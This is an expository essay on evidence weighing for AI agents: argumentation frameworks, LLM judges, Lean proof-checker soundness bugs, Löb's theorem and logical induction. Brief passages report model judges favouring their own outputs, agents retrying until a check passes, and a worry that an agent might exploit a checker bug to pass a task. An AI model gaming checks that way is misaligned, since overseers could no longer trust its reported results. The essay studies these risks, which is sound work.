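Suppose a library is deciding whether to deny a man access. The rule that people who misbehave may be denied access is the strongest of three, the rule that professors may have access is second, and the rule that snoring is misbehaving is the weakest. The premise that he snores is also less certain than the premise that he is a professor. The last-link principle compares only the two rules about access, so the library may deny him access. The weakest-link principle also counts the less certain premise and the weakest rule, both of which are in the argument against him, so he may stay.

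Modgil and Prakken report that some researchers prefer last-link for legal rules like these, because the real conflict is between the two rules about access. They also give a factual example with the same structure. A man was born in Scotland, which suggests that he is Scottish and therefore likes whisky, but he is also a fitness lover, which suggests that he doesn't. Here weakest-link seems better, because doubt about whether he is Scottish should weaken the conclusion that he likes whisky. An agent that reviews trials also makes factual inferences, and with last-link it would ignore a shaky guess early in a chain as long as the final step was sound. Weakest-link avoids that but, like Pollock's rule of the same name, doesn't account for how doubt builds up over many steps.

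### Graded strength

In a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, arguments can support as well as attack each other, and each has a base strength between 0 and 1. An update rule then turns base strengths into final ones. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, set out several such rules, including the widely used DF-QuAD. It first computes a balance:

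balance = Π (1 − strength of each attacker) − Π (1 − strength of each supporter)

A product with nothing in it counts as 1. The final strength is then

- base × (1 + balance) if the balance is zero or negative,
- base + (1 − base) × balance if it is positive.

Suppose the agent gives "the drug also protects the kidneys" a base strength of 0.6. One note supports the claim at 0.5 and one study attacks it at 0.8. The balance is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the final strength is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Now suppose the agent's memory contains copies of the supporting note:

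| Copies of the note | Balance | Final strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 | 0.12 |
| 1 | −0.30 | 0.42 |
| 2 | −0.05 | 0.57 |
| 3 | +0.075 | 0.63 |

DF-QuAD counts every copy as new support, and three copies are enough to raise the claim above its base strength despite the study against it. The agent must therefore merge copies before applying DF-QuAD. Partly dependent sources need a discount like the one for repeated reports, but the formula has no term for it.

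DF-QuAD also gives odd results at extreme strengths. As Alfano and colleagues point out, a single attacker of strength 1 reduces an unsupported claim to 0, whatever its base strength. Adding a second such attacker and one supporter of strength 1 returns the claim to its base strength, because both products are then zero.

### What the numbers mean

A final strength of 0.42 does not mean that the claim has a 42% chance of being true. If the notes are independent and their strengths are probabilities, the balance is the probability that at least one supporter holds minus the probability that at least one attacker holds, which is not the probability of any event. Without the supporting note, however, the result of 0.12 is the probability that the claim's own argument holds and the attacker's does not.

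Different update rules can also give very different results. Alfano and colleagues consider a claim of base strength 0.5 with one attacker at 0.9 and supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. DF-QuAD gives it 0.19, a rule called quadratic energy gives 0.37, and one based on Euler's number gives 0.41. They propose further rules, arguing that these give more intuitive results. Data can't settle which rule is best until someone says what the number should predict. An agent that needs a probability could find out how often claims with a strength near 0.42 turn out to be true and use that frequency instead.

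Probabilistic argumentation gives numbers with a clear meaning. It considers every combination of arguments that might hold and works out which claims survive in each. A claim's number is the total probability of the combinations in which it survives. Like exact evaluation of provenance expressions, this can take an enormous amount of computation, whereas DF-QuAD needs only one pass through a graph without cycles.

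### Strengths in cycles

If arguments attack or support each other in a circle, a program can start from the base strengths and repeat the update to see whether the numbers settle. Suppose roots A and D attack each other, with base strengths of 0.9 and 0.6. DF-QuAD settles at 0.78 for A and 0.13 for D, which are exactly the probabilities the agent got earlier by ruling out the case in which both hold. The match does not extend to larger conflicts. With three mutually incompatible roots at 0.5 each, the update gives each root 0.27, while its probability is 0.25.

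The strengths do not always settle. If A and D both had a base strength of 1, they would alternate between 1 and 0 each round. In *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation*, Rapberger, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested standard update rules on artificial frameworks and found that the strengths settled in only about 70% of cases. With new rules that work directly on the assumptions behind the arguments, they settled in 90%.

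Even when strengths settle, however, they may be unjustified. If two notes support each other and nothing attacks them, DF-QuAD drives both to 1, even from base strengths of 0.1. The grounded extension avoids this fault with attacks because it starts from the empty set and adds only arguments that the set already defends. An agent that uses graded strengths should first remove circular support, as a truth maintenance system does.

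### Acceptability under dispute

Defenders of argumentation can reply that it was never meant to estimate probabilities. For Dung, a statement is believable if someone can successfully defend it against opposing arguments. On this view, a claim's status describes how it stands in the debate so far.

That helps an agent defend a recommendation to a clinic, which will want to know which objections the agent considered and how it answered them. A probability of 0.78 does not contain that information. But a claim can also be accepted because nobody looked for objections. Until someone carried out the audit, X had no attackers and was fully acceptable by Dung's definition. Accordingly, He and Liu state that a LARA status does not establish that a claim is true or that its measurements are accurate.

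LARA partly addresses this with mandatory questions. For example, an argument from a controlled experiment has to cite evidence that the researchers assigned patients at random and studied enough of them. If an answer is missing, the program rejects the argument, and a claim with no other support has the status "gap". A question about other medication would have exposed the weakness in X before the audit. Someone still has to think of the right questions, and the agent still needs a probability to decide how much to rely on the claim.

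### Extracting arguments from text

The calculations above need a graph of attacks and supports, which ordinary documents do not supply. In *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) built such graphs from ten debates of about 320 words each. A specialized model found about ten arguments per debate. It had an F1 score of 0.92 for finding arguments in earlier tests, but that score does not cover identifying the relations between them. A small general model, Qwen2.5 7B, then judged whether each argument attacked, supported or was unrelated to each earlier one.

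The method for setting base strengths is questionable because it favors predictable wording, which is not evidence. A model first rates each argument from 0 to 1, and the system then adjusts the rating by how predictable the argument's wording was, given the debate so far. If a familiar slogan and a surprising finding were both rated 0.6, this adjustment alone could move the slogan up to 0.78 and the finding down to 0.42.

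### Whether models follow the rules

In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) gave four models debates as plain lists of arguments and asked them to rank the arguments by strength. They compared the models' rankings with those from QuAD (a close relative of DF-QuAD), which had access to the attacks and supports between arguments. On short online debates, the average rank correlation was 0.11 with a simple prompt and 0.46 with three worked examples. On debates from the play *Twelve Angry Men*, the best correlations were 0.43 for an act with 11 arguments and about 0.3 for acts with 33 and 39.

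The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, are now old. A low correlation is also not clearly a failure. Sanayei and colleagues gave every argument the same base strength, so the QuAD rankings reflect only the pattern of attacks and supports, whereas the models read the arguments and could also judge their quality.

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by using symbolic problems with exact answers. Its 1,440 problems cover 12 tasks in ASPIC+, such as working out a claim's status or adding an argument that defeats it. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, solving 82.4%, though the test did not include Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models. Gemini solved only 57.5% of the problems that asked where the support for a claim fails and which defeaters are responsible. With partial credit, its average score on these problems was 93.6 out of 100. But in an agent's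 store of notes, a diagnosis that misses one defeater can still leave an unsound claim in place.

Gemini solved 92.9% of the last-link problems and 71.8% of the weakest-link ones. Deveci and colleagues generated the two groups separately, so the problems may differ in ways other than the rule. When they gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, the same 60 weakest-link problems under the last-link rule, its success rate on questions about status rose from 16.7% to 26.7%. Switching last-link problems to the weakest-link rule made no clear difference. It would be unfortunate if models find weakest-link harder, since it is the better rule for factual claims.

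Training on such problems raised the small model's success rate on new ones from 20.4% to 53.3%. Most of the gain came from constructing arguments, where success rose from 24.4% to 80.0%. Success at analysing existing arguments rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%. On Belief-R, a separate test in ordinary language, the model almost never revised an earlier conclusion when new evidence required it, both before and after training.

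An agent can leave the calculation of these statuses to a program and use the model to find arguments and objections. Deveci and colleagues compared two independently written programs of this kind, which agreed on the grounded status of every claim in 11,400 evaluations.

### Whether a framework improves decisions

Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, tested this division of labour on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about the outcomes of debates, court cases and Wikipedia discussions.

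| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 74.4% |
| ArgLLM: the model writes arguments for and against, DF-QuAD combines them | 64.6% |
| Perplexity Decider, a model that scores given answers, alone | 77.0% |
| Qnt-Arg: arguments from each speaker's side, Decider's score as base strength | 78.4% |
| Qnt-Arg with a neutral base strength of 0.5 | 74.8% |

ArgLLM, the older method, made the decisions much worse. Han and colleagues' method, Qnt-Arg, did best, but it beat the score it started from by only 1.4 points. When that starting score was confident, at 0.8 or more for either answer, the argumentation corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

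The source of the arguments seems to matter a good deal. Even with a neutral base strength and ArgLLM's simpler way of rating arguments, Qnt-Arg got 72.4% right. Most of its remaining lead over ArgLLM probably comes from starting with what the speakers said, whereas ArgLLM asks the model for arguments on both sides of every claim. A capable model can write a plausible objection to almost anything, so an objection the agent requested from a model is weak evidence that something is wrong.

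Letting software do the calculation helped. DF-QuAD got 78.4% of the questions right, while DeepSeek got 75.1% when Han and colleagues gave it the same finished graph, with all its strengths, and asked it to decide. But these questions suit argumentation unusually well, because many are about who persuaded an audience or a court, not what is true.

On fact-checking, the results were less favourable. ArgRAG, which builds a graph from retrieved passages and computes the claim's strength, scored 3.5 to 15.7 points lower than DeepSeek did when given the same ten passages. Han and colleagues' second method, Qlt-Arg, lets more credible passages attack less credible ones that contradict them, then tells the model which passages the grounded extension accepts. On CONFACT, a set of questions with conflicting sources, it raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.3%. The acceptance labels alone lowered accuracy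 to 76.7%, so the improvement depended on also giving the model the credibility scores.

In 73% to 94% of the fact-checking cases, depending on the dataset, the grounded extension accepted every passage, so the labels could not help the model choose between them. On CONFACT, Qlt-Arg beat a decision model reading the same passages by 8.5 points when the extension excluded at least one passage and by 2.5 when it accepted them all. Han and colleagues therefore tried using the method only when the extension excluded a passage, and plain retrieval otherwise. This combination beat plain retrieval alone in all six settings, by 0.2 to 3.1 points.

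## Checks, proofs and the limits of self-certification

Argumentation programs work out a claim's status given the objections raised so far. An agent can also test the claim directly by running code, looking for new data or asking a second model. The likelihood ratio for passing such a test is the rate at which correct claims pass divided by the rate at which wrong claims pass.

### What a pass is worth

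In the earlier example of a long chain, the probability that a claim is true settled at 0.667, or odds of 2 to 1. Suppose the agent applies a check that passes 95% of correct claims and 20% of wrong ones. A pass multiplies the odds by 4.75, which makes them 9.5 to 1, a probability of 0.905. A failure divides the odds by 16 and lowers the probability to 0.11.

The value of a second pass depends on whether the two checks make the same mistakes:

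| Second check | Correct claims that pass again | Wrong claims that pass again | Probability after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 95% | 20% | 0.98 |
| Partly shared errors | 98% | 60% | 0.94 |
| Identical errors | 100% | 100% | 0.905 |

Running the same test again on the same input belongs in the last row. It adds nothing, however often the agent repeats it.

Lowering the pass rate for wrong claims usually helps more than raising the pass rate for correct ones. If the check passed 10% of wrong claims instead of 20%, the probability that a claim is correct after passing once would be 0.95. If it passed every correct claim but still passed 20% of wrong ones, that probability would be only 0.91.

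A 20% false-pass rate becomes critical when an agent can keep trying until something passes. If ten different attempts are all wrong, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The agent should therefore record its failed attempts along with the pass. If only one wrong claim in a million passed, ten wrong attempts would get one through about once in 100,000 cases, and retrying would be nearly harmless.

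### Four kinds of check

Checks also differ in which part of a derivation they test. Suppose the step from trial report A to c2 ("the effect grows with dose") has a reliability of 0.95, so c2 has a support probability of 0.855.

- **Executed code.** The agent calculated the dose effect with a program, and a second program recalculates it from the same table. If this check passes 99% of correct results and 5% of wrong ones, a pass raises the reliability of the step to 0.997 and c2 to 0.898.
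- **Fresh observation.** The agent finds an independent dose study that agrees, and trusts it at 0.8. This adds a root, and c2 rises to 1 − 0.145 × 0.2 = 0.97.
- **Re-derivation.** The agent reads the report again and reaches the same conclusion. This adds little if it tends to misread the report in the same way each time, as the small model in Bara's experiment did.
- **A model judge.** A second model reads the report and the note and decides whether one supports the other. The value of its approval depends on its two pass rates, given what the first model wrote.

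Only the fresh observation can raise c2 above 0.90, the ceiling set by the trial report. It is also the only one of the four checks that keeps its value for c2 if the journal retracts the report. The agent should therefore store each check in the derivation graph with the check's own roots, rather than mark the claim "verified".

Running code can also miss errors, because a test covers only the inputs it uses. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source software on huge numbers of generated inputs, yet Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude found bugs in such software that had gone unnoticed for years.

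### Model judges

A judge's overall accuracy does not determine how strongly its approval supports a claim. If 90% of the notes in a store are correct, a judge that approves everything is 90% accurate, but its approval is no evidence that a note is correct. The best single model in Kohli's test was right 72% of the time. If a judge with that accuracy did equally well on correct and wrong claims, its approval would have a likelihood ratio of 2.6, which would raise the probability that a claim is correct from 0.667 to 0.84.

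Models used as judges may also favour their own work. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences between two answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. GPT-4 also gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher, but the researchers considered their data too limited to establish a bias. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng trained models to recognize their own summaries and found that the better a model became at this, the more it preferred its own summaries.

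These models are long out of date, and both experiments measured preferences between texts, not whether a judge accepts false claims. The mechanism is still a reason to measure pass rates separately for a judge's own output. If favouritism raised the pass rates in the first example from 95% to 98% for correct claims and from 20% to 40% for wrong ones, a pass would bring the claim's probability to 0.83 instead of 0.905.

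### Why it helps to check early

Suppose a chain has 20 steps, each with a reliability of 0.98, and a wrong step makes everything after it wrong. The agent applies the same check as before to each block of steps and redoes any block that fails. Each new attempt is independent of the last.

| Check after every | Probability that all 20 accepted steps are right | Average steps carried out | Average checks |
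|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 0.905 | 28.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 steps | 0.912 | 24.6 | 2.5 |
| 5 steps | 0.915 | 22.8 | 4.6 |
| 1 step | 0.918 | 21.4 | 21.4 |

Checking early mainly limits the damage an error can do. It hardly changes the final probability, at least when a check works as well on a long block as on a short one. If step 3 goes wrong and the only check comes after step 20, the agent builds 17 more claims on the mistake, and other agents may already have used some of them. With a check after step 5, the agent has built only two. The early check also removes the mistake before it can make unrelated mistakes more likely, as errors in the history did in the experiment with running totals.

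The benefit of a check fades if the agent continues without another one. In the long chain where the probability settles at 0.667, passing a check raises one claim's probability to 0.905, but the claim five steps later has a probability of 0.77 and the one ten steps later 0.71.

### Proofs and their checkers

A proof assistant is a program in which people or models write mathematics precisely enough for software to check every step. In Lean, one of the most widely used, a component called the kernel determines whether a proof is accepted. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), a set of lecture notes from MIT, describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The result doesn't depend on whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, or on how many attempts it took.

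Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued on this basis that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates while writing a proof, because the checker will reject invalid steps and the model can try again. He thought it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker, so he was assuming that the pass rate for wrong proofs is practically zero.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with help from AI, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The conjecture says that if you keep halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1. As de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions, and the false proof exploited this. Another researcher reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows. Lean's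 developers posted a fix within an hour of his report.

Two other checkers show how much the independence of errors matters:

- nanoda, which a different programmer wrote in another language, did check the part that the kernel skipped. But the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug, and the false proof was built to fit both.
- lean4lean had the same bug as the kernel, because its handling of these definitions was a translation of the kernel's.

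Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura replies in effect that the method still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs, one in the kernel and one in the independent checker nanoda, whose developers had fixed theirs a week before anyone reported the kernel's. Both points are fair. Independent programs rarely have matching bugs by accident, but someone who searches for a proof that exploits a bug in each can get it past both, so pass rates measured on ordinary mistakes don't apply to such a search.

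Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's checkers once models became good at looking for them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner has not yet seen an agent attempt this without being told to.

Developers have responded with more checkers and better ones. The Lean Kernel Arena tests them on valid and invalid proofs, and ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept and then by how many valid ones they reject. Accepting an invalid proof is the worse error because it can make every later result worthless, whereas rejecting a valid one creates extra work. Lean now comes with four extra checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's supervision. When an AI-written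 proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to help check it.

Whether a proof justifies its conclusion also depends on its axioms, which are roots of the derivation graph. An author could make any theorem provable by adding a false axiom. The Lean tool Comparator, listed in the Reservoir package index, guards against this by accepting a solution only if it proves the named theorems using only permitted axioms. It can also check the proof with a second kernel.

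Anyone who hasn't run the checker still relies on the word of someone who has. In Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician recounts running out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

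### Whether the statement says what was meant

A kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what its author had in mind. The Xena Project gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

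People would notice that mistake because they couldn't prove the statement. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. For about 38 of those results, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper.

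Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied the Xena Project's questions to 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved. A "checked" mark on those statements would have been wrong even though every proof was valid. An agent should therefore attach the mark in its store to the formal statement and treat the translation into ordinary language as a further step with its own reliability.

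### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations, such as the rotations of a cube, that can be combined and undone. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The proof that mathematicians have a complete list of the finite simple groups is about 15,000 pages long, spread across more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite this proof in Lean. The work took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of code.

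The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but 34 were noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) calls this a key theorem in the classification and notes that it is true although its proof was wrong. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) proves it differently.

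Mathematicians had thus been relying on a true claim whose recorded justification was faulty. In truth maintenance terms, a new justification replaces the faulty one, so results that use the theorem can stay. Without the new justification, every result that depended on the theorem would have lost that support, even though none of them was false.

The part that still needs checking is much smaller than the proof. The Xena Project counts about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions behind the formal statement, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional groups that belong to no family. The definitions come from an AI-generated library, and the Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the ones for the sporadic groups carefully. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that they are right.

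This is less circular than it sounds, because if a definition described the wrong group, the list would probably omit a real one, and the theorem would then be false and unprovable. But the argument works only for errors that make the theorem false. If a definition were loose enough to admit extra groups to the list, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove, and only someone who read the definitions would notice.

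### Proofs about software

Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove that programs built from 123 software libraries do not crash. The proofs took a few weeks, and the kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant, checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out what they cover:

- 239 entry points, the places where existing tests call the libraries
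- every input smaller than 64 megabytes
- single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor
- a model of how Linux behaves, with a fixed amount of memory

Within these bounds the proof covers every possible input, which no test could do because there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million inputs of that size. The proof gives no guarantee beyond the bounds, so a library may still crash when two threads use it at once, or return a wrong answer without crashing. An agent that shortened the result to "these libraries are free of bugs" would leave out these conditions.

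In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind proved properties that matter more directly to users, by verifying the code that the messaging app Signal uses to encrypt messages. One property is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. The trusted lines define "secure" and describe how the processor carries out instructions. Reviewers therefore have to read only 0.4% as many lines as the proof contains, but a mistake in those lines could undermine the result without any kernel detecting it.

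### Löb's theorem

The proof about con-leche shows that everything the checker accepts has a model in set theory and therefore contains no contradiction. But de Moura points out that the proof assumes set theory is consistent, and that the official Lean kernel checked it. Programmers can depend less on any one kernel by using several, but a limit that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 prevents them from entirely eliminating assumptions like the consistency of set theory.

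Let T be a formal theory with clearly specified axioms and enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. Write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem states:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The formula □P → P means "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, a theory can prove this formula only for statements P that it can already prove, although one might expect a sensible theory to prove it for every P.

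The argument uses three facts about provability. If T proves P, then T proves □P. T proves that provable premises have provable consequences: □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). And T proves □P → □□P. Now suppose T proves □P → P.

1. By the method of self-reference that Kurt Gödel introduced, there is a sentence S that T proves equivalent to □S → P. In effect, S means "if S is provable, then P".
2. By the first two facts, T proves □S → (□□S → □P).
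3. By the third fact, T also proves □S → □□S, so it proves □S → □P.
4. Together with the assumption □P → P, this gives □S → P.
5. That formula is equivalent to S, so T proves S. It therefore proves □S, and by step 4 it proves P.

If T could prove that everything it proves is true, it would prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove 0 = 1. So if T is consistent, it cannot prove its own soundness. It cannot even prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

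A reasoner T can use its own proofs despite Löb's theorem. Once T has proved P, it can use P without any further principle. If an equally strong system supplies a complete proof of P, T can check the steps and prove P too. But the theorem prevents T from establishing in advance, without seeing the proofs, that whatever it or its equal goes on to prove will be true.

A stronger theory can do this for a weaker one, as when set theory proves that the usual axioms of arithmetic are sound. But that only moves the question to set theory, which cannot prove its own soundness either. This limit applies to formal proof, whereas Romanchuk and Bondar's self-licensing theorem concerns how software labels its records.

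### Trusting a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) how this affects an agent that designs its own successor. The agent takes an action only if it can prove in a theory T that the action achieves its goal, and the successor is meant to follow the same rule.

The agent cannot check each of the successor's actions in advance, because it doesn't know which situations the successor will face. It knows only that the successor will prove that an action achieves the goal before taking it. To approve the design, the agent has to infer from the existence of such a proof that the action will achieve the goal. If the successor uses the same theory T as the agent, this inference requires T to prove that whatever T proves is true, which Löb's theorem rules out. The agent could approve a successor that uses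 a weaker theory, but not one that reasons as well as it does.

There are several proposed ways round this, each with a cost:

- **Start with trust to spare.** Take a theory T₀, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that T₀ is sound, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉. After ten replacements, the supply runs out.
- **Leave the number of levels open.** A constant κ can stand for an unspecified number of remaining levels. Every generation can then use the same rule, but it accepts a successor's result only with κ − 1 in place of κ.
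- **Allow trust without any limit.** This invites what Yudkowsky calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to make sure that someone presses a button eventually. It can prove that its successor will see to it, so it leaves the button alone. Each successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses it.
- **Replace proof with probability.** Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2013), in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, showed that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and be almost exactly right. If it gives a statement a probability strictly between a and b, it is certain of that fact. But no program can compute these probabilities in full.

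Language-model agents do not prove theorems before they act, so the obstacle does not apply to them directly. It would matter for a design that relied on a proof that all future versions of a system will be safe. Someone outside the system can avoid part of the problem by checking each successor's proofs as they appear, as Lean's users do, but they must still trust a checker and its axioms.

### Self-trust in logical induction

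In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues found a computable form of probabilistic self-trust. They asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet had time to prove or refute.

"Logical Induction" describes a hypothetical market in which each statement has a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability. A bet on the statement pays 1 if it is true. Each day, a separate program proves more theorems and the prices change. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader with an efficient strategy can exploit, meaning that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

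The shared premise in the drug example shows why this requirement is useful. Claim c3 has support exactly when the trial report, A, holds. An agent that multiplied its numbers would price "c3 has support" at 0.882 and "A holds" at 0.90. A trader could buy the first bet, sell the second, and gain 0.018 whatever happened. A reasoner that kept making this mistake would lose without limit, so a logical inductor must eventually stop making it.

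Garrabrant and colleagues proved that every logical inductor comes to trust its later beliefs. Roughly, for a statement φ, a later day m and a probability p,

P(φ, given that the probability of φ on day m will be above p) ≥ p,

where P is today's probability. If an inductor assumes that its future self will give φ more than 0.9, it already gives φ at least about 0.9. The exact theorem replaces "above p" with a condition that takes effect gradually around p. With a sharp cut-off, a statement could refer to its own future price and contradict it, as in the liar paradox.

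This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the inductor never proves that its beliefs are sound. It also becomes nearly certain that no proof within any given computable length derives a contradiction from its theory, while the probability it assigns to full consistency stays below 1.

The guarantee is weak for any system with limited time because it holds only in the long run. In general, nobody can calculate when it will start to apply to a given series of questions. An inductor could have poor beliefs for the first million days and still satisfy the definition. The known algorithm is also far too slow to run on realistic problems.

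Self-trust does not make an inductor's starting material correct, either. If the program that supplies its theorems uses a false axiom, the inductor will come to believe the consequences and expect to keep believing them. Similarly, the drug agent's confidence that its next review will confirm c2 is a prediction about the review and adds no evidence about dose. A new dose study would add such evidence.
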